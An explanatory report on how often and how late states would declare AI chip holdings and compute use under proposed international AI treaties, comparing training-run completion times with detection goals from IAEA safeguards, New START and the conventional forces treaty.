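# Reporting Frequency and Time Lags in Compute Treaty Declarations

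## What states would declare, how often and how late

A compute declaration is a report in which a state tells other states, or an organisation they have set up together, how much AI hardware it has and what that hardware has been used for. Several proposed agreements to limit AI development would rely on such reports. "Compute" means processing capacity for training and running AI, and treaty drafters are drawn to it because inspectors can count it. Code and data are easy to copy, whereas chips are expensive and sit in buildings that draw a great deal of power. A single manufacturer, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced chips, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*.

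Annual declarations delivered six months late would give no useful warning, and daily declarations would reveal more to rivals than most states could accept. The schedule has to fall somewhere between the two, and choosing it requires a few definitions and some simple arithmetic.

### Chips, training runs and their units

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty with definitions. It defines an AI chip as a circuit designed mainly for AI computation, and allows for adding other hardware that people could repurpose for it. It defines a training run as any process that adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers inside it that determine its behaviour. This covers the long first training of a new model and any later training of an existing one.

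The size of a training run is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic operations on numbers such as 1.5. Scher and colleagues propose prohibiting runs above 10^24 FLOP and requiring approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24. They describe these thresholds as best guesses. For scale, they estimate that training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in mid-2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP.

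Chips differ in speed, so a simple count of them is a poor measure of computing capacity. The usual solution is to convert everything into H100-equivalents. One unit is the capacity of one Nvidia H100 processor, or 989 trillion operations per second in a common 16-bit number format. Running at full speed for a day, one H100 would perform about 8.5 × 10^19 operations (FLOP), but real training runs reach only part of the peak speed. Scher and colleagues assume a faster 8-bit format and half of peak speed, which they call realistic but optimistic. On those assumptions, sixteen H100s would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP. Because H100-equivalents measure speed, checking compliance with a treaty limit on total FLOP also requires knowing how long the chips ran.

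### Holdings and use

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) propose that an organisation declare both what it owns and what it does with it.

A report on holdings lists the chips a state has on a given date. The register that Scher and colleagues propose would give the location, type and quantity of chips in every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents. It would also record how the chips are connected and their serial numbers, where those exist. A data centre on such a list is called a declared site, and one that the state has left off is called a hidden site.

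A report on compute use describes activity over a period. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives an example for an AI company that used 64% of its compute for research on making models more capable, 19% for serving customers, 4% for classifiers that guard against misuse and 4% for other research, and left 7% idle. Producing such figures requires a log of workloads. On the proposal's website, Dean and Larsen (2026) ask each company to enter every workload in a database with its GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip working for one hour). Their sample entries also give the chip type, the user and the model.

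Holdings reports and use reports each supply some information the other lacks. A holdings report lists the chips at a site on a single date, so it misses any that leave the day after one report's date and return the day before the next. A truthful use report would include whatever those chips did in between. But percentages of use can't be interpreted without a total, which comes from the holdings report. Drafters can also add change notices, which are triggered by events such as a planned chip transfer rather than by the calendar.

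### The interval plus the lag

Each report has a reference date, which is the day it describes or, for a report on compute use, the last day of the period it covers. The reporting interval is the time from one reference date to the next. The reporting lag is the time from a reference date to the delivery of the report. Baker and colleagues picture a verifier who checks compliance "periodically, at a chosen frequency", and choosing the reporting interval is a large part of choosing that frequency.

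Suppose the interval is 90 days and the lag is 30 days, and a state doubles the number of chips at one site just after a reference date.

| Day | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | Reference date of report A |
| Just after 0 | The state doubles the chips at the site |
| 30 | Other states receive report A, which describes day 0 and so omits the new chips |
| 90 | Reference date of report B |
| 120 | Other states receive report B, the first to include the new chips |

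The change stays unreported for 120 days, the interval plus the lag. Report A arrives on time on day 30 and is accurate as of its reporting date, but it reassures readers about a site that changed a month earlier.

Suppose reference dates are I days apart and each declaration is delivered L days after its reference date. A change that occurs t days after one reference date is first covered by the declaration for the next, so it stays unreported for I − t + L days. If changes occur at random times, t averages half the interval and the mean delay is I/2 + L, which is 75 days in the example. If a change occurs just after a reference date, the delay is close to I + L.

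Because the treaty fixes the reporting calendar, a violator can plan around it, and the best day to start is the day after a reference date. Planners therefore take the worst-case delay, 120 days, and compare it with the completion time, which is how long a violator needs to finish a prohibited training run once it has started. The same calculation applies to declarations of compute use. A run that starts just after day 0 falls into the period ending on day 90, and other states read about it on day 120. If the run takes only 100 days, the model is already finished by then.

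In the worst case, an extra day between reports delays warning of a violation as much as an extra day of lag. Monthly reports delivered 90 days late therefore give no earlier warning of a well-timed violation than quarterly reports delivered 30 days late, since the delay is 120 days under either schedule. On average the monthly schedule is slower, at 105 days against 75, and it triples the paperwork. A negotiator who accepts a longer lag in exchange for more frequent reports may not get earlier warning.

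### What a report can reveal

These calculations assume that the report is true. A state that has decided to train a prohibited model is unlikely to declare it, and the UN Scientific Advisory Board says more generally that self-reporting does not replace outside checks.

Baker and colleagues distinguish four ways a state might cheat. It might describe a workload falsely, such as by recording a training run as customer service. It might report a forbidden workload honestly and hope that nobody notices the missing approval. It might omit some of the work done at a declared site. Or it might use a hidden site that appears in no report. Someone who has only the reports can be sure of catching just the second kind of violation. Since a violator will choose the method least likely to be discovered, good checks on three of them do little if the fourth goes unchecked.

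States would be asked for reports mainly because a report commits the state to a claim that others can test. If a state has declared 20,000 chips in a building and an inspector finds 30,000, the inspector has found a violation. Without the declaration, the inspector would have no declared figure to compare the count with. Inspectors can also use the declaration to find out which buildings to visit and which serial numbers to look for, and analysts can compare one report with the next, or the declared workloads with the electricity that a site consumed. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, reduces the auditors' job to two checks of this sort: whether the compute they can see follows the declared allocation, and whether there is compute they cannot see.

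For now, these checks work much better on holdings than on use, because counting chips is easier than confirming what they computed. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computation today but could after five years of serious effort. David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, also finds in the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification* that the technical tools are not ready, so a treaty to pause training now would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. Much of a use report filed next year would therefore be untestable until the tools improve.

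Honest reporting can expose violations that a government doesn't know about, and these may be common. A company might, for example, use rented chips to exceed the training limit without telling its government. The government may discover the training run when it collects companies' records for its declaration. The draft by Scher and colleagues would then oblige it to report and halt any run above the thresholds. The reporting interval therefore also sets how often, at a minimum, a government checks its own industry. A careless company doesn't time its breach around the reporting schedule, so the average delay is the better guide in these cases.

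Baker and colleagues would use the same duty to assign blame. A government should notice a violation at home sooner than a foreign verifier would, so reporting the company suggests that it acted alone, while silence suggests that the government was involved. The inference seems sound for silence but weaker for reports, because a government could back a company's secret run and report it only once discovery looked likely. In such a case, the date of the report relative to the start of the run would be important evidence, and a long reporting lag would make it less informative.

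### Early warning against secrecy

Daily reports with no delay would give the earliest warning, but states won't provide them because the facts that demonstrate compliance are often ones a rival would like to have. Harack and colleagues call this the transparency–security tradeoff and regard it as the central political challenge for some of the agreements they examine.

Baker and colleagues consider declarations of use far more sensitive than declarations of holdings. A full declaration of use would contain model weights, training data and code, which are the main assets of an AI company. A list of data centres is less directly useful to a competitor. They concede that an enemy could treat it as a list of targets, but the same risk did not stop the United States and the Soviet Union from telling each other where their nuclear bases were. The UN Scientific Advisory Board is more worried about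 holdings, and finds the tradeoff most acute where basic facts such as location or capacity could reveal other strategic secrets. Baker and colleagues' ranking is hard to dispute for the detailed use declarations they have in mind, but a use report that contains only five percentages may well be less sensitive than a list of data centre locations.

A longer lag makes the data older when it arrives, and a longer interval makes it coarser. Both protect the reporting state but lengthen the time a violation goes unreported, so any schedule has to balance that protection against the delay.

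The choice of who receives the data can ease concerns about secrecy. The data might go to every party, to a verification body (the organisation, or the other party, that receives and checks declarations), or to the public. The 1991 START I treaty, which cut American and Soviet nuclear arsenals, came with a classified agreement to exchange the coordinates and diagrams of weapon sites without making them public. Scher and colleagues would send the chip register to a technical body, which would also share information about declared training runs with the United States and China for their own checks. Lifland considers it desirable but not essential for the public to see how companies divide their compute. Baker and colleagues would restrict access the most. They would run the compliance tests inside computers that both sides have secured and that could release little more than a verdict, so no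 foreign official would need to read the declaration.

Drafters can set different lags for each of these readers. A verification body could receive a report after 30 days and the public a summary of it after a year. A state can also first hand over a commitment, which is a short code that fixes a record's content without revealing it, and disclose the record later.

### What is in force and what people have proposed

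As of early December 2026, no agreement in force appears to oblige states to declare their compute. The latest arrangements between the United States and China, the two countries that matter most here, include no duty to report chips or training runs, as officials have described them. At a summit in Washington in September, the two countries agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", in the White House wording quoted by ChinaTechNews.com in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported that the two presidents agreed in November that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, as Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC.

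The duty to declare compute appears in proposals. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) sets out an early draft treaty for a moratorium on dangerous AI development, borrowing principles from the nuclear non-proliferation and chemical weapons treaties. Scher and colleagues propose training limits and a register of chip clusters that states would update at least every 90 days. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a lighter system, in which a developer notifies its government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and cloud companies verify that notice before providing large amounts of compute.

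The newest proposals start with companies. Lifland wants AI companies to report regularly on how they use their compute and outside auditors to check the reports. Larsen and Dean would also cap the share used to make models more capable, which they think could give governments about a year to build something more durable. One candidate they name is *AI 2040: Plan A*, which Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, describe as an ambitious international effort to control the pace of AI development. Lifland and colleagues suggest that domestic regulation might well come before international coordination. Governments would then already be collecting compute reports from their own companies when they negotiated a schedule for sending them abroad.

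## How long a prohibited training run takes

Reports can warn of a violation in time only if the interval between them plus the reporting lag is shorter than the time needed to complete a prohibited training run. Choosing a reporting schedule therefore starts with estimating how fast a violator could work. Nuclear inspectors have relied on a similar estimate since the 1970s, when they had to decide how often to check plants holding material that a government might secretly turn into a bomb.

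### How nuclear inspectors set their deadline

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that governments do not divert material from civilian nuclear plants to weapons. Its standard agreement with states calls for "timely detection" of the diversion of "significant quantities", but gives no number for either. An advisory group proposed numbers in 1977. Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, notes that the group meant them as provisional guidelines for planning inspections and the agency accepted them as such.

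A significant quantity is roughly the amount of nuclear material from which a state might be able to build one bomb, allowing for losses in manufacturing. The IAEA (2022) sets it at 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. For low-enriched uranium, the usual fuel of nuclear power stations, it is 75 kg of uranium-235, and a state would have to enrich the uranium further to use it in a weapon.

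Conversion time is how long a state would need to turn its nuclear material into the finished metal parts of a bomb. The IAEA assumes that the state already has every plant it needs, has rehearsed the process with substitute materials, and has built and tested the rest of the device. The estimate excludes the time needed to transport the material and assemble the bomb. Conversion time depends mainly on the form of the material. Plutonium metal needs only shaping, while plutonium in spent reactor fuel must first be chemically separated.

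| Starting material | Conversion time | Detection goal (2001) |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7–10 days | One month |
| The same materials in pure compounds or unirradiated mixtures | 1–3 weeks | One month |
| The same materials in irradiated fuel | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium, or thorium | 3–12 months | One year |

In 2001 the IAEA defined detection time as the longest period that may pass between a diversion and its discovery, and said it "should correspond approximately to estimated conversion times". IAEA planners applied this principle through the goals in the right-hand column, which they used to decide how often to inspect a plant. For irradiated fuel and low-enriched uranium, the goal equals the upper end of the conversion time range. Metal and compounds share a goal of one month, which is longer than either range.

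All three goals concern an abrupt diversion, in which a state takes a whole significant quantity at once. A state might instead remove the material a little at a time. For plutonium outside irradiated fuel, the limit is then one year from the first removal, according to Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman (2014), in *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?*

### The dispute over the one-month goal

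Cochran tested the estimate of 7–10 days for making bomb parts against the bomb that the United States dropped on Hiroshima. He calculated that the enrichment plant at Oak Ridge had not produced enough uranium for it before about 14 July 1945. Shipping the metal to Los Alamos took two days, and the last finished parts left by plane on 26 July. Los Alamos must therefore have made those parts in nine days or less. He concluded that the estimate is sound and that the one-month goal is "puzzling", since a state could finish its bomb parts about three weeks before the deadline for detecting the theft.

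Cochran also argues that even detection within ten days would come too late. The agency's staff would have to write a report for its board, the board would have to go to the UN Security Council, and governments would then need time to apply pressure. He would set each goal at the bottom of its conversion range. For metal and compounds, he recommends barring states without nuclear weapons from holding a significant quantity, because no inspection schedule could give enough warning.

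The main reply is that the conversion times already assume the worst case, since few governments have a secret plant ready, a rehearsed process and a bomb that lacks only its core. Cochran himself cites an Oak Ridge study which found that a small, crude plant for extracting plutonium from spent fuel would take four to six months to build and would then yield 10 kg in about a week. A government that diverted the fuel before it started building would give inspectors months to notice. This is a good answer for most states, but not for one that built its plant in secret first, and the IAEA based its inspection rules on the premise that it could not rule out such a plant.

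The agency accepts longer detection times for a state where it has found no sign of undeclared nuclear activity. Kuperman and colleagues object that this requires great confidence that it can find every secret plant. Some of the slack in the goals is also due to what governments wanted. Jennekens and Lovett (1989), in *The Role of Timeliness in IAEA Safeguards*, observed that many member states valued assurance that nothing had gone missing more than deterring theft through early detection.

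Weekly stocktaking could reveal an abrupt loss of one significant quantity, but Kuperman and colleagues point out that a stocktake at a large plant takes about a week. Measurement is also imprecise, because plutonium powder sticks to pipes and collects in corners. They calculate that inspectors relying on accounting alone at a reprocessing plant that handles 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year could be 95% sure of noticing a loss only if it reached 246 kg, enough for more than thirty bombs. The IAEA could not meet its original standard of detection and adopted a looser one based on what its instruments could measure. Holdings would be easier to track under an AI treaty, because chips are whole objects that inspectors can count exactly.

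### From chips to days

The counterpart of conversion time for a training run follows from simple division:

completion time = FLOP ÷ (number of chips × FLOP per second per chip × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips reach in practice. It is always below 100%, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another.

Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit arithmetic and 50% utilisation, at which an H100 delivers about 9.9 × 10^14 operations per second. Sixteen H100s deliver 1.58 × 10^16, so they would take 632,000 seconds, or 7.3 days, to perform 10^22 FLOP. A run of 10^24 FLOP, their limit, would take a hundred times as long, or two years. They chose 16 H100-equivalents as the largest cluster that could go unmonitored partly because a two-year run is impractical.

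On the same assumptions, larger clusters would need the times below.

| H100-equivalents | 10^22 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7.3 days | 2 years | 200 years |
| 100 | 28 hours | 117 days | 32 years |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 11.7 days | 3.2 years |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | 117 days |
| 100,000 | 1.7 minutes | 2.8 hours | 11.7 days |

A schedule with a 90-day interval and a 30-day lag can leave a violation unreported for 120 days. With 10,000 chips, a violator could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP three days before the report arrived. About 98 chips would be enough for a run of 10^24 FLOP, and they would cost around $3 million at the 2025 price that Scher and colleagues give.

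Hiding a training run makes it slower. Scher and colleagues think that data centres with 100,000 chips are easy to find and that intelligence services can probably locate those with about 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. A hidden site with 1,000 chips would need more than three years for 10^26 FLOP, so a run of that size would probably have to take place at a site that other states know about, or across many small sites linked together. Hiding would delay a 10^24 FLOP run much less, since 1,000 chips would finish it in 12 days and 100 chips within four months.

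Planners therefore have to decide what size of run the reports should catch. A run of 10^26 FLOP on 10,000 chips passes the prohibited level of 10^24 after only 28 hours. If the aim is to give warning before any run passes 10^24, periodic reports are too slow for a site of that size, and only continuous monitoring of the chips could work. Planners who instead want to stop runs on the scale of recent leading models have almost four months to do it.

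The assumption about speed matters nearly as much. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes 15–35% utilisation for training on the H800, mostly with 16-bit arithmetic. The H800 has the same peak speed as the H100 but slower memory and connections. At 25% utilisation, the middle of that range, the chips train at a quarter of the speed Scher and colleagues assume, so every time in the table is four times longer. The run of 10^26 FLOP would take 468 days on 10,000 chips and 47 days on 100,000.

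The faster figures seem the better choice for setting a deadline, because a government that risks exposure will probably put good engineers on the job. The IAEA assumes a rehearsed process and a plant that is ready for the same reason. However, states would have to report about four times as often as they would under the slower figures.

### How long real runs have lasted

Companies tend to use better hardware to train larger models rather than to train models of the same size faster. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the resources behind AI models, has collected the lengths of many training runs. Some of the best-known language models appear below, with the time each would take to train on 100,000 H100-equivalents under Scher and colleagues' assumptions.

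| Model | FLOP | Actual length | On 100,000 H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (OpenAI, 2020) | 3.1 × 10^23 | 15 days | 52 minutes |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI, 2023) | 2.1 × 10^25 | 95 days | 2.5 days |
| Falcon-180B (Technology Innovation Institute, 2023) | 3.8 × 10^24 | 180 days | 11 hours |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra (Google DeepMind, 2023) | 5.0 × 10^25 | 100 days | 5.8 days |
| Llama 3.1-405B (Meta, 2024) | 3.8 × 10^25 | 89 days | 4.4 days |
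| Grok 3 (xAI, 2025) | 3.5 × 10^26 | 90 days | 41 days |
| EXAONE 4.0 32B (LG, 2025) | 2.7 × 10^24 | 133 days | 8 hours |

Five of these seven runs lasted less than 120 days, so all five could have ended before a quarterly report with a 30-day lag revealed them. The two longer runs were small for their time, which suggests that their developers had fewer chips.

In a separate analysis of 38 leading language models released since 2020, Epoch AI estimates that training times have grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year. Most of that growth seems to have come early. Between GPT-4 and Grok 3, compute rose about seventeenfold while the length of the run hardly changed, so the extra compute came from more and faster chips. The runs of 2023 to 2025 give little support for extrapolating the trend, which would predict a leading run of seven or eight months in late 2026 and might lead planners to conclude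 that slower reporting would be enough.

The newest model in Epoch AI's list of run lengths dates from July 2025, and the evidence from 2026 covers how much compute runs use, not how long they take. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the compute used to train the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, and the largest runs have probably passed 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI puts the largest known run, for xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. A run of that size would take 58 days on 100,000 H100-equivalents. Companies have probably trained larger models since Grok 4.

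Epoch AI also argues that training runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile. Suppose a company must finish a model by a fixed date but can choose when to start. If it waits, it can use better algorithms and chips, but it has less time to train. Epoch AI estimates that each year algorithms become three times as efficient and chips deliver 1.35 times as much computation per dollar. Together, these gains compound at a continuous rate of g = ln 3 + ln 1.35, or about 1.4 per year. If the deadline is D years away and the company waits s years to start, the amount of useful training is proportional to (D − s) × e^(gs). This is largest when the training time, D − s, equals 1/g, which is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months.

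Epoch AI estimates that the longest training run that makes commercial sense would last 6.1 to 14.2 months, a range that reflects uncertainty in two growth rates. Annual reports would probably be too slow even for a run of that length, because a well-timed violation would stay unreported for at least a year.

The nine-month figure is a poor guide to the longest run a violator might attempt, because it depends on progress that a treaty may be meant to stop. Scher and colleagues would restrict research on algorithms as well as the size of training runs. If algorithms stopped improving and chips kept improving at their present pace, the same formula would give about 40 months. A violator might then run a small hidden cluster for years with little disadvantage, apart from a risk of discovery that grows each month.

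### Where the nuclear comparison breaks down

The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb changes slowly, even if Cochran is right that the IAEA's significant quantities are about eight times too high for a skilled designer. The compute needed for a given AI capability, by contrast, falls every year. At Epoch AI's estimated rate, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today would take a third as much in a year and a ninth in two years. On 10,000 chips, the training time would fall from 117 days to 39 and then to 13. A reporting interval that gave useful warning when states signed the treaty could therefore be too long two years later.

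Scher and colleagues set their limit of 10^24 FLOP below the level they expect to be dangerous, partly to leave room for such progress. The technical body in their draft would learn how fast algorithms were improving from the medium-sized runs it monitored. Its head could lower the training limits at once if security required it, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the governing council approved it. The list of things the head could change this way does not include the reporting interval. It probably should, since better algorithms make reporting intervals and training limits obsolete for the same reason.

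A developer can also train in stages, saving a partly trained model and carrying on weeks later or in another building. It can add chips halfway through and finish sooner than its initial chip count would suggest. The completion time in the formula is time spent computing, which a violator could spread over several reporting periods so that no single period looked suspicious. Nuclear inspectors face the same tactic when a state removes material gradually, and they deal with it by keeping a running account of the material. A compute treaty would similarly need to add up the stages of a model's training, so that ten stages of 10^23 FLOP each count as a prohibited run of 10^24 FLOP.

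A violator may also be able to start from an existing model. Scher and colleagues count 50 to 100 models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, many of them free to download. Their draft therefore sets a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP for further training of existing models. On their assumptions, 100 chips would reach it in 12 days. Much of this further training now uses reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and learns from how well they score. Denain and Wu assume a utilisation of 5–20% for it. At 10%, with 16-bit arithmetic, the same 100 chips would need about 117 days, so the type of training can affect the deadline as much as the number of chips.

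Inspectors might have more time than the formula allows, because before the final run that produces a finished model, a company spends heavily on experiments, on generating training data and on models it never releases. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs accounted for 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024, and for 12.3% and 22.6% at the smaller Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax. They warn that spending is not the same as FLOP, since experiments use chips less efficiently. This matters less for a reporting schedule, which depends on how long the chips are busy, and spending on chip time reflects that fairly well. If the final run takes a tenth of the chip time, a project that did all its work on the same 10,000 chips would need more than three years to produce a model trained with 10^26 FLOP in its final run.

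Planners should not count on those extra years. A violator could do many of the experiments before the treaty took effect, or in runs small enough to be legal. It could also copy methods that others had already found to work. Denain and Wu looked for signs that companies behind the leaders save on experiments by copying, and found a pattern consistent with this at MiniMax but not at Z.ai. With data on only three companies, the question remains open. Planners should assume that the preparation is complete and only the final run remains. The IAEA makes a very similar assumption about a state whose bomb factory is ready.

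The most serious difference is that a finished model can be copied. A state that diverts 8 kg of plutonium has material for about one bomb, and other governments may still be able to find it and secure its return. A trained model is a file, and once copies exist in several places, nobody can be sure of having deleted them all. Late discovery would still have some value, because running a model on a large scale takes many chips, and other states could demand that the violator switch them off. But the best time to act is well before the run ends, since a run stopped on day 100 of 117 leaves a model with 85% of its planned training.

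Cochran's complaint about diplomacy therefore applies even more strongly here. The interval, the lag and the time governments need to respond must add up to less than the completion time. If a response takes 30 days, a run of 117 days leaves 87 days for the interval and the lag combined. A site with 100,000 chips could complete the same run in under 12 days, before the response took effect. Cochran's solution for plutonium metal was to keep it out of most states' hands. The equivalent for AI would be a limit on how many chips may work together without inspectors watching them continuously.

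## Scheduling reports on chip holdings

A state's chip count changes only when someone delivers, moves or scraps chips, so other states can keep track of it without a daily count. For stocks of this kind, arms control negotiators have usually scheduled three kinds of report from each state: a full inventory at the start, a new full inventory on fixed dates, and a notice when something on the list changes between those dates.

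Inspectors can check the inventories and the notices against each other. Suppose a site lists 20,000 chips in January, and notices over the next three months report 3,000 arriving, 1,200 leaving and 50 destroyed. The April inventory should then show 21,750. If it shows 21,900, either 150 chips arrived without a notice or somebody miscounted, and inspectors know which site to ask about.

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals for AI agreements and found that seven include a registry of chip locations. Article V of the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues includes all three parts of the schedule and sets a deadline for each.

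### The three deadlines in Article V

Article V covers every cluster with more than 16 H100-equivalents. Within 120 days of the treaty's entry into force, each state must find its clusters, bring them into declared sites and submit a register of them. It must send an updated register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice of any planned transfer of chips, whether at home or abroad.

The 120 days cover both locating chips and moving them into declared sites. Scher and colleagues think governments could locate the large data centres within days or weeks. Moving smaller groups of chips could take longer, because operators may first have to build space for them. Until a government submits the register, other states have no list to check, and 120 days is just long enough for a violator with 10,000 chips to finish a run of 10^26 FLOP. Other states would have to discover such a run through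 their own intelligence. Negotiators could shorten this gap by asking for the list early and allowing the full 120 days only for the moves.

The 90-day update has no stated reference date or lag. Article V requires only that each register be "updated and accurate". If that means correct on the day of delivery, the lag is zero and the longest delay is 90 days, compared with 120 days under a 30-day lag.

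The transfer notice gives the earliest warning because it comes before the chips move. The treaty's technical body must approve each transfer, and inspectors may watch it. When chips cross a border, both states must also settle the route, custody and receipt with the technical body. Two weeks' notice should leave time for the paperwork and for inspectors to travel. In an emergency, a state may move the chips first and give notice as soon as practicable. The technical body then checks that the move took place as reported. Sales between member states carry a presumption of approval, so in most cases the notice would serve to keep the records complete.

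Broken chips stay on the register as working chips until the technical body has arranged to have their destruction certified. Otherwise, a state could declare working chips broken and run them elsewhere.

The transfer notice might not cover an owner who links two declared sites. The draft treats chips in separate buildings as a single cluster if the connection between them is fast enough, so the owner could double the size of a cluster this way without moving any chips. The link might not be reported until the next register, up to 90 days later. Requiring a notice for new connections between sites would fix this.

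Scher and colleagues explain the 16-chip threshold at some length, noting, for example, that few individuals own that many chips. They would also consider lowering it to eight. They give no reason in their notes on the article for choosing 90 days or 14 days, so negotiators have little cause to treat either number as fixed.

### Starting with the largest sites

Scher and colleagues also describe a staged start. States might declare data centres with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents in the first 10 days, those with more than 10,000 in the next 30 days, and smaller ones later. Staging could better match how quickly intelligence services learn to find smaller sites. They compare this approach to the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty, which left underground nuclear tests legal because such tests were hard to detect.

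The first stage fits the training times well. A site with 100,000 chips would need 11.7 days for a run of 10^26 FLOP, so the 10-day deadline falls just before the run could end. The second stage fits less well, since any site with more than about 29,000 chips could finish the same run before day 40. Lowering the first stage's threshold from 100,000 chips to 30,000 would solve most of this problem.

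Scher and colleagues caution that staging might give states more opportunity to hide chips and set up secret data centres. How serious this is depends on the last deadline. If the smallest clusters must still be registered by day 120, their owners get no more time than under a single deadline. But an owner could split a site of 12,000 chips in two so that both halves fell into a later stage. Article V already forbids splitting clusters to avoid registration, and a staged version would need the same rule at every size threshold.

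European governments found another way to get a list early in the 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, which limited tanks, artillery, aircraft and other heavy weapons. Under its *Protocol on Notification and Exchange of Information*, each state handed over its figures on signing the treaty and then had 90 days to correct them. The corrected figures still described its holdings on the day of signature. A rough list of chips at signature would likewise give other states a baseline months before the final register. A government planning to cheat could still hide chips during the negotiations, but it would have less time to do so.

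### How notices kept a six-monthly list current

New START limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons from 2011. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 and the treaty expired in February 2026, but it remains one of the best models for combining inventories with notices.

The first inventory described the two arsenals as of 5 February 2011, and each side had until 22 March, 45 days later, to deliver its figures, according to *START Counting* in Air & Space Forces Magazine. After that, the two countries replaced the whole database every six months and had 30 days to deliver each update. Without other measures, a change made just after one inventory date could have gone unreported for about seven months.

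Notices cut this to five days for most changes. *New START ABA*, an article-by-article analysis of the treaty, explains that each notice had to give enough detail for the other side to correct its own copy of the database. The sender gave the number and type of weapons, their location, the date of the change and any unique identifier. By May 2012, about 15 months after the treaty took effect, the two countries had exchanged over 2,300 notices, according to the Bureau of Arms Control, Verification and Compliance's *New START Treaty Implementation Update* (2012). That is about five a day, though some will have concerned inspections and other matters. The bureau called the result a "living document". Each six-monthly exchange could then be used to check a list that both sides already held.

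The five-day rule did not apply to warhead numbers, which the two sides updated only in the six-monthly exchange. Negotiators can therefore set different reporting schedules for different facts about the same site. A chip treaty might require prompt notice when chips arrive or leave, but require details such as each chip's rack only in the periodic register.

Each side also had to give at least 48 hours' notice before a solid-fuelled missile left its factory, so that the other could confirm the departure by satellite. The notice period was based on what the recipient needed to do with the information, and the same reasoning could be used to decide whether 14 days is right for chips.

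The conventional forces treaty required full exchanges less often, once a year. States delivered their figures on 15 December for the forces they would have on the following 1 January, so the lag was minus 17 days. A change just after 1 January would not appear in an annual report for over eleven months. To cover the months between reports, a state had to send a notice within five days of any change of 10% or more in a unit's holdings of a category of weapon. Each annual exchange also included totals of the weapons that had entered and left service, which other states needed for the bookkeeping check.

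| | New START | Conventional forces treaty | Draft by Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| First inventory | Within 45 days of entry into force | At signature, and again 30 days after entry into force | Within 120 days of entry into force |
| Full update | Every six months | Every year | At least every 90 days |
| Lag of the update | Up to 30 days | Minus 17 days | Not stated |
| Notice after a change | Within 5 days, except for warhead numbers | Within 5 days, for changes of 10% or more in a unit | Only for emergency transfers |
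| Notice before a change | 48 hours before a solid-fuelled missile leaves its factory | 42 days before a permanent change in the structure of forces | 14 days before any transfer |

A negative lag, where the report is due before the reference date, could suit chips rather well. If every transfer needs 14 days' notice, a state knows on 1 March what it should hold on 15 March, apart from emergency moves. Breakdowns would not change the forecast, because broken chips stay on the register. The state could therefore deliver its register two weeks early, and inspectors could bring it with them on the reference date.

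### Why chips are harder to list than missiles

New START covered 1,989 launchers at the first data exchange, 1,124 of them American and 865 Russian. The two countries sent roughly 0.9 notices a year for each launcher. Koopmanschap and Barten, using Epoch AI's data, estimate that the world has 20.2 million frontier AI chips, about ten thousand times the number of launchers. At the same rate per chip, countries would send about 18 million notices a year.

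Grouping chips into shipments makes the number of notices manageable. If a tenth of the world's chips moved each year in lots of 1,000, about 2,000 notices would be enough, close to the yearly total under New START. Lots of ten would require 200,000. The draft treaty requires notice and approval for "any planned transfer", regardless of size, and would probably need to set a minimum size.

START I, New START's predecessor, assigned a number of warheads to each launcher instead of limiting warheads directly, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*. Counting launchers therefore gave an upper limit on warheads. Inspectors could similarly count servers and assume that each one was full. This would be enough to enforce a cap on a state's chips, but inspectors would need the actual number of chips to detect that someone had removed half of them from their servers.

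Private ownership of chips makes reporting harder than their number does. The American and Russian governments owned the missiles they declared and knew where they were. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them, but has matched only 15% of them to specific facilities. Epoch AI relied on public sources and looked for large sites, and governments could learn much more by requiring owners to report. Even so, each state's register would depend on reports from many companies, so the state's deadline has to leave time for companies to report first. If companies report 10 days after the reference date and the government takes 20 days to check their figures, the lag is 30 days.

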